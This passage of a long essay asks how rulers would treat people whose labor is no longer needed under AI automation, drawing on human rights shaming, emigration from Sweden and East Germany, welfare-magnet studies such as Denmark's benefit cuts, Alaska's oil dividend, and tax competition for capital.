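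Roth's argument helps explain why Cold War embarrassment did more to end legal segregation, as in *Brown v. Board of Education*, than to end Black poverty. It also fits two later disputes over AIDS drugs in South Africa. In 2001, after protests in many countries, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that could bring in cheaper medicines. Campaigners then turned to the South African government, which was restricting a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, although the manufacturer had offered it free. In 2002, the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide it more widely. In both disputes, campaigners could identify who was blocking access to medicine and what they should do instead.

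Leonard Rubenstein, then head of Physicians for Human Rights, replied to Roth that besides shaming, foreign organizations could help local groups lobby for money and plan better services. Amon (2023), who spent a decade at Human Rights Watch, recalls considerable opposition to Roth's view there too. Human Rights Watch's campaign for pain relief criticized Indian rules that required hospitals to get four or five licenses to buy morphine, the kind of target Roth favored. But the campaign also pressed governments to train health workers and budget for palliative care, and its staff worked with officials as well as criticizing them. Human Rights Watch closed its health division in 2018.

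Even a clear legal victory may not bring much relief. In 2000 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the government's housing program was unreasonable, but Irene Grootboom, for whom the case is named, died in 2008 still waiting for adequate housing. Riaz (2017), in *From ‘Prisoners of Conscience’ to ‘Prisoners of Poverty’*, found that shaming over housing in Kenya led to concessions and better laws, but violations continued.

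A government with large revenues from AI could easily afford an income for everyone, so it would have more trouble claiming that poverty kept it from doing more. But if foreign companies owned the AI systems, the government could reasonably say that the money was abroad, and critics would again have no single violator to name.

### A UN investigator in America and Britain

Rich countries already have trouble claiming that they lack resources. In December 2017 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, toured the United States, which has signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights but never ratified it. He reported that 40 million Americans lived in poverty, 18.5 million of them in extreme poverty. He also warned that planned tax cuts would increase inequality, but Congress passed them within a week of his visit.

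American officials denied a violation on anything like this scale and, using a different measure, put the number of people in extreme poverty at about 250,000. Nikki Haley, the ambassador to the UN, called it "patently ridiculous" for the UN to examine poverty in America. The United States left the UN Human Rights Council days before Alston presented his report there in June 2018, though the main reason it gave was that the council was biased against Israel.

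In rural Alabama, Alston had seen raw sewage around the homes of people who could not afford septic systems. In 2021 the Justice Department began investigating whether officials had discriminated against Black residents of Lowndes County, which had the same problem. Alabama's health department agreed in 2023 to stop seeking penalties against residents who lacked sanitation and to help fix the problem. Local activists had campaigned for years, so Alston probably deserves little credit. But the government had acted on a charge of discrimination after dismissing criticism over poverty, as Roth would have expected. The Trump administration ended the agreement in April 2025.

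Britain has ratified the Covenant, but its government was hardly more welcoming when Alston visited in November 2018. He said that a fifth of the population, 14 million people, lived in poverty, and that cuts to benefits had been a political choice. Amber Rudd, the minister responsible for benefits, objected to his political language. Her department later called his final report "a barely believable documentation of Britain."

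Rudd softened some policies in 2019. She dropped a plan to apply the two-child limit on benefits to families whose children were born before the limit began, and she cut the longest penalty for breaking benefit rules from three years to six months. But the freeze on most working-age benefits ran until 2020 as planned. In November 2025, after long pressure from charities and its own members of Parliament, a Labour government announced that it would abolish the two-child limit.

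Alston gave campaigners in both countries figures and headlines, but no ally or lender attached a cost to ignoring him.

### Who still applies pressure

For decades the United States applied much of the international pressure on governments that abused their people. In February 2025 Trump ordered an end to American participation in the UN Human Rights Council. In November the United States skipped its own Universal Periodic Review, which only Israel had done before. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations, about half of them UN bodies.

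The State Department still publishes its annual human rights reports, but the August 2025 edition was much shorter and left out whole subjects. It found no credible reports of significant abuses in El Salvador, where the previous edition had listed killings and torture. Fariss's problem could now be reversed, and countries could appear to improve because American officials record fewer abuses.

The UN human rights office had about $90 million less than it needed in 2025 and lost around 300 jobs. Its head, Volker Türk, said in December that it was in "survival mode." The United States also ended most of its foreign aid programs that year, including grants to groups that collect evidence of abuse. The cuts therefore weakened both the local groups and the outside pressure that Murdie and Davis had found useful.

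Benardo and Waraich (2025), in *¿Tienen futuro los derechos humanos?*, argue that authoritarian leaders have become immune to criticism and that the media have lost influence. But according to Foreign Policy In Focus, Roth thinks even ruthless dictators care about their reputations, although disinformation, bots and AI have made shaming harder. An essay in The Ideas Letter's *Is it all about power?* traces the human rights movement's past authority to liberal states that were powerful and willing to use diplomatic coercion. The evidence on outside pressure suggests that losing those states' help would matter more than any change in how dictators feel about criticism.

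Some international pressure continues. In March 2025 the Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on a warrant from the International Criminal Court over killings in his war on drugs. The government handed him over only after his family's alliance with President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had collapsed, so the court depended on a split in the elite. Meanwhile, the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and on the UN's investigator for the Palestinian territories.

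The European Union can still apply pressure through trade. One of its programs cuts tariffs for poorer countries that ratify and apply 27 international conventions, including the Covenant. In 2020, under a related program, it withdrew tariff-free access for about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to Europe because of political repression, though Cambodia's government did not give way. Such a penalty could hurt even a ruler who no longer needed workers, because tariffs also reduce the profits of automated factories. But a rich country that neglected its poor would have no such tariff cuts to lose.

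## Emigration, immigration and who can leave

People whose government ignores its foreign critics can try to leave, but leaving puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler wants them to stay and another state will let them in. In 1980 Fidel Castro let about 125,000 Cubans sail from the port of Mariel to Florida, and his government put some prison inmates and psychiatric patients on the boats. The boatlift embarrassed him, but it also rid him of critics and of people his government had to feed.

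Of the things that make rulers want people to stay, taxes are the easiest to measure.

### What a resident adds and costs

A resident's net fiscal contribution is what they add to public revenue minus what the state spends on them. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30 percent and spends 12,000 a year on each resident. Someone who earns 50,000 a year pays 15,000 in tax, for a net contribution of 3,000. Someone with no income costs the state 12,000. Someone who receives 1 million a year from investments pays 300,000, for a net contribution of 288,000, which is enough to support 24 people with no income.

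A government that cared only about its budget would want to keep anyone with an income above 40,000 and want everyone else to leave. If automation cut the first person's pay from 50,000 to 20,000, she would cost the state 6,000 a year. The treasury would then gain if she carried out a threat to emigrate, but the investor's threat would be as strong as before.

Real budgets are more complicated because children cost money now and pay taxes later, and some spending, such as defense, hardly rises when one more person arrives. The calculation also leaves out what residents are worth to employers and landowners, who have often had much influence over who may immigrate.

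### Votes for settlers

On the eve of the American Revolution, all thirteen colonies had a property qualification for voting. Most states that joined the union later did not. Engerman and Sokoloff (2005), in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World*, argue that competition for settlers was part of the reason. Landowners on the frontier expected new arrivals to lower wages, raise land prices and pay taxes, so they offered the vote, cheap land and public services to attract them.

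Midwestern states competed openly for immigrants in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1848 Wisconsin made it easier for foreigners to vote, and Michigan and Indiana soon followed. Michigan's 1850 constitution let immigrants vote after two and a half years in the state if they had declared that they intended to become citizens. The state told its first immigration commissioner to spend half his time in New York and half in Stuttgart. Some immigrants valued the vote enough to mention it in letters home.

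Competition was probably not the only reason the new states adopted a wide franchise. Frontier settlers tended to own similar amounts of property, so it was harder to justify giving the vote to some white men and not others. But Congress does not seem to have pushed the states into it, since until 1811 it required voters in territorial elections to own land.

The states made this offer only to people they wanted. Delaware, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Pennsylvania barred Black men from voting at about the time they relaxed their property rules for white men. On the eve of the Civil War, Black men could vote only in New York and five New England states, and New York required only them to own property worth $250. Maine's constitutional convention of 1819 announced that nobody would lose the vote for lack of property "unless he be a pauper." A man who depended on public support therefore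 could not vote in Maine, just as he could not in Britain.

Western territories also wanted women. In 1870 the American West had about 330 men for every 100 women aged 15 to 49. Wyoming Territory had given women the vote in 1869, and some western legislators hoped that women's suffrage would attract women from the East. Only about 8 percent of women in the West had paid jobs, so the territories were not mainly looking for employees, although settlers' wives did a great deal of unpaid work.

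Braun and Kvasnicka (*Men, Women, and the Ballot*, 2010) studied when each state and territory gave women the vote. They found that a shortage of women was the most important reason for early adoption, probably because men gave up less power where women were scarce. After women gained the vote, men would still have 77 percent of the potential votes with 330 men for every 100 women, but only 49 percent in the Northeast, which had 95 men for every 100 women. Braun and Kvasnicka treat the hope of attracting women as a minor motive that could have mattered only at first, because it does not explain why the West stayed ahead for more than forty years.

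A country might likewise give full rights to a few newcomers without jobs but not to millions. The territories also had a reason to want people that was unrelated to work. Under the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, a territory north of the Ohio River could become a state once it had 60,000 free inhabitants, whether or not they had jobs.

### The Swedes who left and the Swedes who stayed

In the eighteenth century the French statesman Turgot predicted that America's openness to the oppressed "will oblige the European governments to be just and enlightened." Sweden is a good test of this prediction because about 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States, when the country had only about five million people.

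*Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) compared roughly 2,400 Swedish municipalities to see whether emigration changed local politics. People might have left some places because landlords or employers there were harsh, which would distort a simple comparison, so Karadja and Prawitz looked for emigration that began by chance. Unusual frosts ruined harvests between 1864 and 1867, and hungry people could leave more cheaply if they lived near Gothenburg or Malmö, the main emigration ports. Emigrants wrote letters and sent home prepaid tickets, so the frosts still influenced who left decades later. Karadja and Prawitz measured the extra emigration from places with both frost and a nearby port, after allowing for the separate effects of each.

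Where emigration was twice as high, membership in unions and the Social Democratic Party was 2.3 percentage points higher, enough to move an average municipality into the top tenth for membership. These places also had more strikers in the general strike of 1909. Local welfare spending per person in 1919 was about 40 percent above the average for each doubling of emigration. Spending was already higher in high-emigration municipalities in 1918, when a rich voter could still cast up to 40 votes in a local election, so the wealthy may have conceded some of this money before ordinary people could vote for it.

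Emigration probably helped the people who stayed by making it less dangerous to join a union. Employers often fired and evicted union members, but a worker with relatives in America had somewhere to go. In the town of Ljusne, the main employer owned every building and banned political organizing. After the company fired leading Social Democrats in 1906, more than a hundred workers emigrated. The national press covered their departure, which badly damaged the owner's reputation. When the plant closed the next year, the company said it would pay pensions to its older workers.

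Swedish landowners worried about a labor shortage, and other members of the elite worried about losing young men who would have served in the army. Parliament debated restrictions on emigration but never passed them, and in 1913 a large public commission recommended reforms to persuade people to stay. Not every proposal aimed to make workers more independent. In a 1904 debate on helping poor farmers buy land, the minister of agriculture openly discussed whether to keep the plots so small that the new owners would still have to work for others.

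The same need for labor gave Black Americans some leverage in the South, where most of them could not vote. Karadja and Prawitz cite the economic historian Robert Margo, who found that politicians improved Black schools because Black families might otherwise move away, though those schools remained far worse than white ones.

The Swedish numbers are disputed. Pettersson-Lidbom (2022), in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, objects that Karadja and Prawitz ignored migration within Sweden, measured emigration badly and did not properly separate its effects from those of other local differences. After correcting for these problems, he finds no relationship between emigration and politics. Karadja and Prawitz had answered an earlier version of his criticism in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”* (2020), arguing that their measure of emigration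 had not biased the results and that his stricter comparison left too little variation for a precise estimate. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the landowners' worries are documented independently of the statistics.

### East Germany before and after 1989

Emigration can also weaken the people who stay. Hirschman originally argued that the people who leave are often those who would have complained most, and Karadja and Prawitz mention a study which found that emigration from Italy after the 2008 financial crisis held back political change.

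East Germany tried for four decades to control both exit and voice. Close to three million people, many of them young and skilled, left for West Germany between 1949 and 1961, until the government built the Berlin Wall. It was much less strict with retired people. From 1964 it let pensioners visit relatives in the West, and the West German state paid for those who stayed. The government also got rid of critics by letting West Germany buy the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners.

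In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Thousands more crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to leave. Others answered that they were staying, and this second chant worried the East German government more. About 70,000 people marched there on October 9, and the police did not shoot. A month later the government opened the Berlin Wall.

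Hirschman (1993) concluded that emigration and protest together brought down the East German regime, after decades in which people had experienced them mainly as alternatives. Leaving is usually a private decision, but so many people left at once that everyone noticed. The exodus alarmed loyal citizens who had no plans to leave, and some of them began to demand reform.

*Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) presents a theory of how emigration affects protest. When people leave, those who stay learn that others are unhappy too, but they also lose friends and neighbors who might have marched. In an earlier study, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found that protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined.

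The East German government built the Wall to keep its workers, and it ran short of hospital staff when workers left in 1989. Protesters could see from any large exodus that the regime was in trouble, so it mattered less to them whether the people leaving were workers. But pensioners had been free to leave for twenty-five years without causing a crisis.

West Germany admitted East Germans because it regarded them as its own citizens. It took in the old and sick as well as the employable, and labor had little to do with the decision. Being able to move west gave East Germans unusual leverage after the Wall opened. About 2,000 a day were moving in January 1990, and crowds chanted that if the West German mark did not come to them, they would go to it. The West German government wanted them to stay in the East, and in July it extended its currency to East Germany, converting wages and pensions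 at a favorable rate of one to one.

That threat worked just as well for people without jobs, and perhaps better, because they would have been more expensive to take in. But it worked only because West Germany could not easily refuse them. A rich state that can close its border has a cheaper option. In 2016, for example, the European Union promised Turkey up to €6 billion to support refugees there, as part of a deal in which Turkey would stop people from crossing to Greece.

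### Who can move now

Far more people want to emigrate than can. Gallup estimated in 2023 that 16 percent of the world's adults, more than 900 million people, would like to settle permanently in another country. The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7 percent of the world's population.

Many rich countries choose immigrants by how much they are likely to earn. Australia's main points-based visa is open only to people under 45 who score at least 65 points, and being between 25 and 32 is worth 30 of them. Applicants get more for good English, a degree and experience in a skilled job. Since July 2025 most people applying for Britain's skilled worker visa have needed a job that pays at least £41,700. Even in the European Union, where citizens of one country can move freely to another, those who do not work must have health insurance and enough money to avoid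 becoming a burden on the host country if they stay longer than three months.

In September 2025 Donald Trump imposed, initially for one year, a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for workers still abroad. American employers use these visas to hire skilled foreigners. With the tax and costs used earlier, a worker earning $150,000 would add $33,000 a year to the budget, so the fee is worth about three extra years of that worker's net contribution, but employers will pay it only while they want the worker's labor.

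On the same day, Trump created the Gold Card, which offers permanent residence to foreigners who give the government $1 million and pay a $15,000 processing fee. Applications opened that December. Buyers don't have to work, and their $1 million would cover 83 years of public spending on them at $12,000 a year. If machines took over most jobs, employers would have less reason to pay for visas, but the government would have just as much reason to sell residence to the rich.

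Not every country welcomes rich foreigners, though. In April 2025, Spain stopped giving visas to people who bought expensive property, partly because of anger about housing costs. But New Zealand relaxed the rules for its investor visa the same month.

Governments also admit people for reasons other than money. Nearly two thirds of those who became permanent residents of the United States in fiscal year 2023 qualified as relatives of citizens or residents. But governments can restrict these routes too. Trump cut the limit on refugees from 125,000 to 7,500 for fiscal year 2026. In January 2026 the State Department paused immigrant visas for people from 75 countries, including many who were joining relatives, saying that immigrants from those countries relied too much on public benefits.

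Some countries recruit people who have stopped working, provided that someone else supports them. Panama offers residence to foreigners with a lifelong pension of at least $1,000 a month. If governments paid citizens an income from AI that continued after they moved abroad, people without jobs might have a real choice of where to live. They would lose most of that choice if the payments ended when they left the country.

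### If supporting people becomes cheap

Matthew Yglesias argues in The Argument that the case for immigration would no longer hold if demand for labor collapsed. Americans worry about crime, but most accept that well-managed immigration helps the economy, and its supporters have relied on this argument for a generation or two. They also point out that immigrants in the United States use less public assistance than people born there. In many European countries, immigration benefits the budget less clearly, and the politics are harder. If there were no jobs for immigrants to fill, Yglesias says, admitting them would mean taking money from voters and giving it to people who cannot vote.

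Yglesias expects this to start before machines can do everything. If AI replaced only office workers, many of them would look for manual jobs, and employers would need fewer immigrants to fill those jobs. He allows that countries might still want a few exceptionally skilled immigrants, and perhaps care workers.

However, Yglesias's point that automation would make welfare more affordable for citizens could apply to foreigners too. In the earlier example, a resident without an income costs 12,000 a year. Suppose a country would pay 200 a year to have one more resident, perhaps because its leaders want to govern a larger nation or to be admired for their generosity. That is too little to make a difference today, but if AI cut the cost of a decent life to 100, the country would gain by letting the person in. A migrant would need only one of the world's nearly 200 countries to be in this position.

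States have often wanted people for reasons unconnected with their work. American territories wanted enough inhabitants to become states. Israel took in nearly a million people from the former Soviet Union after 1989, including many pensioners, under a law that admits Jewish immigrants whether or not they can work. But Israel and West Germany both admitted people they considered their own, and neither made the same offer to the rest of the world.

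Even a mild dislike of newcomers could also outweigh a slight preference for having more people. If residents would give up 300 a year to keep each newcomer out, they would still object even if newcomers were cheap to support. A country also could not gain much from extra consumers if it had to give them the money they spent. Local shops might benefit, but taxpayers would bear the cost. A foreign pensioner in Panama benefits the country more because the pensioner's money comes from abroad.

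Citizens' willingness to admit newcomers would also depend on what the newcomers receive. Suppose 10 million citizens share an AI income of 1 trillion equally, so each gets 100,000. If they admitted a million people on equal terms, everyone would get about 90,900, and each citizen would lose about 9,100. If they gave each newcomer only 1,000, each citizen would lose just 100. Abundance makes it cheaper to keep someone comfortable, but it also makes an equal share more expensive to give away. Citizens would therefore be tempted to admit people as permanent residents with a small allowance and no vote, much as the Gulf monarchies already let foreigners live there without becoming citizens.

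That could still greatly improve life for someone whose own government had abandoned them. It would do much less for the people left behind, because a government that saw its idle citizens only as a cost would be happy to let them go. East Germany's pensioners could find a better life in the West, but their departure gave the government no reason to raise the pensions of those who stayed.

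## Benefit levels and the fear of attracting the poor

States that compete for residents who pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and services also have an incentive to deter everyone else by offering slightly less generous benefits than their neighbors.

According to the welfare magnet hypothesis, poor people move to places with higher benefits. If governments believe this, each may cut benefits for fear of attracting the others' poor. In such a race to the bottom, competition for residents would hurt the people it was supposed to protect.

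### What one more dollar costs

Suppose a state pays a benefit b to each of n recipients, and a 1 percent rise in b increases n by ε percent, so ε is the elasticity of n with respect to b. If the state raises the benefit by one dollar, it pays n more dollars to existing recipients. It also gains εn/b new recipients, who each receive b, which adds εn dollars. The one-dollar raise therefore costs the state n(1 + ε) dollars.

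If a state pays 100,000 recipients $500 a month and the elasticity of recipient numbers with respect to the benefit is 0.5, raising the benefit by one dollar, or 0.2 percent, brings in 0.1 percent more recipients. Those 100 people cost about $50,000 a month, so the increase costs the state about $150,000 a month, compared with $100,000 if the number of recipients stayed the same.

Suppose a state's taxpayers care about the poor, but less as the poor become better off. An extra dollar for a recipient is worth $2 to taxpayers when the benefit is $500, $1.50 when it is $667 and $1 when it is $1,000. If nobody moved, they would raise the benefit to $1,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, each extra dollar costs them $1.50, so they stop at $667.

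If every state does this, they all pay $667 and nobody has a reason to move. Brueckner (2000) argues in *Welfare Reform and the Race to the Bottom* that no state succeeds in keeping the poor out, and each is less generous than it would have been if the poor could not move. He adds that the term "race to the bottom" is an exaggeration, since the theory predicts lower benefits but not necessarily minimal ones.

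The fear of attracting the poor can lower benefits even when it is mistaken, since politicians only have to believe that people would move. A lack of migration therefore doesn't prove that the fear is harmless.

### Do people move for higher benefits?

Moving is expensive, and most poor people have family and friends where they live. But Borjas (1999) argued in *Immigration and Welfare Magnets* that immigrants have already decided to pay for a long move, so choosing a generous state over a stingy one may cost them little extra.

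Borjas tested this with American census data on households that received cash welfare. California's benefits had been average in 1970 but were among the highest in the country by 1990. According to NBER's *Immigrants Tend to Live in High Welfare Benefit States* (1999), 45.4 percent of recently arrived immigrant households on welfare lived in California in 1990, compared with 28.9 percent of those not on welfare. For US-born households, the figures were 11.5 and 9.6 percent. The pattern remained when Borjas left out Mexicans, who might have chosen California because it was close, or people from the main refugee-sending countries.

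These figures show where people on welfare lived, but not why they moved there. A family might have gone to California for a job and then lost it. *Immigration, Legal Status, and Public Aid Magnets* used a national survey of farmworkers that recorded their legal status, and found no support for the idea that people migrate for welfare. After Congress restricted immigrants' benefits in 1996, some states replaced the lost benefits and others didn't. The economist Neeraj Kaushal found that this difference had little effect on where newly arrived, less-educated single women settled.

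Americans who move between states seem to care much more about jobs than about welfare benefits. The political scientists Paul Peterson and Mark Rom found that poverty grew in states with high benefits, but Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the "Race to the Bottom" in State Welfare Policy*, point out that generous states also tended to have better jobs. They studied 48 states from 1961 to 1990. If neighboring states' benefits fell by 10 percent, a state's poverty rate rose by only 0.05 percentage points the next year, compared with 0.86 points if their retail wages fell by 10 percent. When Berry and colleagues left out most of the job and wage measures, the apparent effect of benefits more than tripled.

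This is less reassuring about a future without jobs than about the present, because poor Americans moved toward higher wages. If few people earned wages, wage differences between places would matter less. Benefits might then become the main financial reason to choose one place over another, and migration could respond more strongly to them.

### Denmark's cuts for newcomers

Refugees are a closer match for people in that future, because few of them find work quickly. In Denmark, only about 10 percent had a job a year after arriving. In July 2002 a new government, which relied on an anti-immigration party for support, cut cash benefits by up to half for new immigrants from outside the EU and a few associated countries. A center-left government restored the benefits in 2012, and a center-right one cut them again in 2015 and advertised the cut in Lebanese newspapers.

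*The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis* (Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven, 2019) compared immigration to Denmark from outside the EU with immigration from inside it, since only immigrants from outside had their benefits changed. The 2002 benefit cut reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, or 3.7 percent of the affected immigrants already in Denmark. Net immigration recovered after 2012 and fell again after 2015. The number of people coming to work or study did not fall, and they could not claim the benefits. The published version (Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven, 2020) put the elasticity of migration with respect to benefits at 1.3.

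Adema (2026) thinks this is far too high. The study counted only people aged 30 or over, to avoid the effects of a new age limit for marriage migrants, and measured immigration by the yearly change in their number. It therefore counted immigrants who had lived in Denmark for years as new arrivals when they turned 30. When Adema counted arrivals and departures instead, the average shortfall after 2002 shrank from 3,900 people a year to 1,900. Denmark had also made asylum and family visas harder to get in 2002, and fewer people were leaving Iraq and Afghanistan.

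Adema compared Denmark with other European countries that received people from the same places. He estimated an elasticity of 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of immigrants living in Denmark, and neither is clearly different from zero. Restoring benefits in 2012 did not draw many people either. Denmark's share of the Syrians who arrived in these countries fell from 6.6 percent in 2011 to 2.9 percent in 2015. Asylum applications responded more, with an elasticity of 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain.

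The cost formula depends on the number of recipients, so 0.14 is probably the best of these figures to use. At that elasticity, an extra dollar for 100,000 recipients costs $114,000. A government that wanted to be generous could afford that, but a minister who had read only the first study might expect the bill to more than double.

Agersnap and colleagues think the Danish benefit cuts led people to go to countries such as Sweden or Germany instead of Denmark. They do not claim that Danish benefits decide whether someone leaves Afghanistan. Denmark saved money partly at its neighbors' expense, which gave those neighbors a reason to cut benefits too.

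### Do American states copy each other's cuts?

Tommy Thompson became governor of Wisconsin in 1987 after campaigning against welfare benefits that he said attracted families from Illinois. The state cut its benefits that year. Until 1996 each American state set its own payments under Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a program mainly for single mothers, so researchers could check whether other states also cut benefits to avoid attracting poor families.

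In *Welfare Magnets* (1990), Peterson and Rom concluded that poor people did move to states with higher benefits, and argued for a national standard. Brueckner reviewed the research a decade later and found mixed evidence that people moved for benefits, but more consistent evidence that states considered the benefits in nearby states when setting their own. He thought the most plausible reason was that states feared attracting poor people.

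States seem to have copied cuts more readily than increases. Figlio, Kolpin and Reid (1998), in *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments*, studied the combined value of AFDC and food stamps from 1983 to 1994. A state cut benefits by 92 cents for each dollar its neighbors cut, but raised them by only 13 cents for each dollar its neighbors added, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

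Berry and colleagues found a much weaker response, with a state cutting 6 cents in the year after its neighbors cut a dollar, and 21 cents over five years. Part of the gap may come from inflation. States rarely voted for lower payments, but they often left them unchanged while prices rose, so real benefits could fall everywhere at once without any state copying another. Figlio and colleagues checked for this by randomly assigning states imaginary neighbors, and did not get the same results. They admit, though, that they may not have ruled out shocks common to all states.

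*Inequality and Competition in State Redistributive Systems* summarizes a gentler explanation from the political scientist Craig Volden, that states want to raise benefits but hesitate to do so before their neighbors. During inflation, this hesitation makes benefits lose value even if states don't cut them. The typical state's maximum AFDC payment lost about half its purchasing power between 1970 and 1996, although food stamps made up for some of the loss.

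Berry and colleagues also found that a state's benefits tracked low wages more closely than they tracked neighboring states' benefits. When average monthly retail pay in a state fell by a dollar, the state cut its monthly benefit by 14 cents, probably to keep work more attractive than welfare. This would be dangerous during automation, because benefits would fall just as more people came to depend on them. Once few jobs were left, states would no longer have this reason to cut benefits, but they might take years to stop.

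### Residence rules and national money

A state can pay generous benefits without attracting poor people from other states if it refuses to pay newcomers. Before 1969 most American states made new residents wait a year for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). Vivian Thompson, a pregnant 19-year-old with a young child, moved from Massachusetts to Connecticut to live near her mother, and Connecticut refused her application because she had not lived there for a year. In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969) the Supreme Court ruled that such waiting periods violated the right to travel.

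States that dropped their waiting periods also cut benefits by about $16 a month, according to Berry and colleagues, when the average benefit was $660. A separate federal rule that took effect the same summer may have caused some of that cut. But if fear of newcomers caused it, the ruling helped poor people who moved, at a small cost to those who stayed.

California later tried a compromise, paying newcomers during their first year only what their previous state would have paid them. A family of three from Louisiana would have received $190 a month instead of $641. Congress approved such rules in 1996 (*The Real Value of Welfare*, 1999), but the Supreme Court rejected them too, in *Saenz v. Roe* (1999). The Court noted that California could have saved the same money by cutting every recipient's benefit by 72 cents a month, which suggests that paying newcomers full benefits added little to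 the state's costs.

Federal funding addresses the fear more directly. If the federal government pays a third of every dollar, the state's cost in the earlier example falls from $150,000 back to $100,000, and taxpayers choose the benefit they would have chosen if nobody could move. Under AFDC the federal government paid at least half. In 1996 Congress replaced this with fixed grants, so a state had to pay the full cost of any increase in benefits. Brueckner cites a prediction that this change alone would lower benefits by 17 to 25 percent. The number of poor families with children receiving cash assistance fell from 68 in every 100 in 1996 to about 21 in 2020, though new time limits and work requirements explain much of the fall.

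Congress treated old and disabled people differently. Since 1974 Supplemental Security Income has paid those with little money the same basic federal amount in every state, $994 a month for a single person in 2026. States can add to this amount at their own expense, but they can't lower the federal part to keep poor pensioners away. A uniform federal benefit is the better model for people whose labor nobody needs, but it moves the fear of newcomers to the national border, where American courts give far less protection to people who want to come in.

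The European Union is somewhere in between. Its citizens can live in any member state, but in 2014 its highest court let Germany refuse basic benefits to Elisabeta Dano, a Romanian who lived in Leipzig and was not looking for work. A right to move that depends on having a job or savings would do little for people who could get neither.

### Alaska's oil dividend

When Alaska began sharing oil money with its residents, it had to decide how to treat newcomers. In 1980 the legislature voted to pay every adult $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959. Someone who had lived there since then would get $1,050 for 1979, while someone who had just completed a first year would get $50 and could never catch up.

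Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The state argued that long-term residents deserved a reward for their past contributions and that the plan would encourage people to stay. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the plan by 8 votes to 1. The Court reasoned that if a state could distribute oil money by length of residence, it might do the same with schools or police protection. Alaska instead paid $1,000 to everyone who had lived there for at least six months, and it now requires a full calendar year of residence.

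Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982, regardless of whether recipients work or are in need. The dividend has not attracted many people. From 2013 to 2024, more people moved out of Alaska each year than moved in. But the payment was only $1,000 in 2025, which does little to offset the cost of living there. An AI dividend of $50,000 would give people a much stronger reason to move, and under *Zobel*, an American state could not reserve most of it for established residents. The state could keep the dividend small, or ask the federal government to take over both the revenue and the payments. An independent country could also restrict citizenship, as the Gulf monarchies do.

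### Newcomers' benefits in 2025 and 2026

Recent cuts have fallen mostly on people who cannot vote. In July 2025 Congress barred most refugees and people granted asylum from receiving food stamps until they become permanent residents, and ended most of their Medicaid coverage from October 2026. Under the same law, many states will have to pay part of the cost of food stamps from late 2027 if they make too many payment errors. States cannot lower food stamp benefits, but this will give them more reason to make the benefits hard to get.

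Three Democratic-led states also cut back health coverage for immigrants without legal status. Illinois ended its program for adults under 65 in July 2025, Minnesota ended adult coverage at the end of 2025, and California stopped enrolling new adults in January 2026. All three were short of money, so the timing doesn't prove that they were watching each other.

Imitation is easier to see in Europe. In November 2025 Britain's home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced asylum restrictions that drew openly on Denmark's. They included ending the government's legal duty to support asylum seekers. That month Germany's cabinet approved a bill to move Ukrainians who had arrived since April onto the lower benefits paid to asylum seekers. In May an official Swedish inquiry had proposed making newcomers wait five years for many benefits. These governments also faced voters who wanted less immigration,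 and might have made cuts even if they had expected the cuts to deter no one. Adema's results suggest that such cuts would deter few people.

Sweden has gone beyond lowering benefits. Since January 2026 it has offered refugees and some other immigrants up to 350,000 kronor (more than $35,000) per adult to leave the country permanently.

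## Competition for capital, AI firms and data centers

American states subsidize data centers to attract them, usually by waiving taxes on their equipment. If most income went to the owners of machines, a government would have good reason to want the machines inside its borders. But if it could attract them only by not taxing them, they would bring in little money for citizens without wages.

### Why governments hesitate to tax what can leave

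*Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) sets out the standard theory. In its model, many identical local governments share a fixed national stock of capital, which moves to wherever it earns the most after tax, while land cannot move. When one government raises its tax on capital, some of the capital goes elsewhere.

Suppose a state contains machines worth $100 billion and taxes them at 2 percent a year, which raises $2 billion. It then raises the rate to 2.02 percent, a 1 percent increase. If 0.5 percent of the machines leave, revenue rises by about $10 million. If 1.5 percent leave, revenue falls by about $10 million. A higher rate raises revenue only if the tax base shrinks by a smaller percentage than the rate rises.

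Even the successful tax increase costs residents $2 for each extra dollar of revenue. Owners of machines will not accept less than they could earn in another state, so the tax falls on local landowners, who lose about $20 million in income. A new school therefore has to be worth at least twice its cost. In general, if the tax base shrinks by e percent when the tax rate rises by 1 percent, a public service has to be worth at least 1/(1 − e) times its cost.

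If every state raised its tax at once, owners would gain nothing by moving their machines, and they would pay the whole tax. A state that raises its tax alone drives capital away, so each state spends too little. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, governments would rather use a head tax, a fixed charge on every resident, because it drives no capital away, but people without an income could not pay it.

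Automation might make some voters more willing to tax capital. In the model, residents own land, and capital makes their land more valuable. In other versions they also earn wages, which capital raises too. A voter with no land and no job gains from a machine only through the tax on it, so this voter would support any tax increase that raised revenue, though landowners would still object.

### Firms with a reason to stay

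Some firms will accept higher taxes because they earn more where they are. *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization* (Baldwin and Krugman, 2002) shows that a government can tax this advantage up to a limit without losing the firms.

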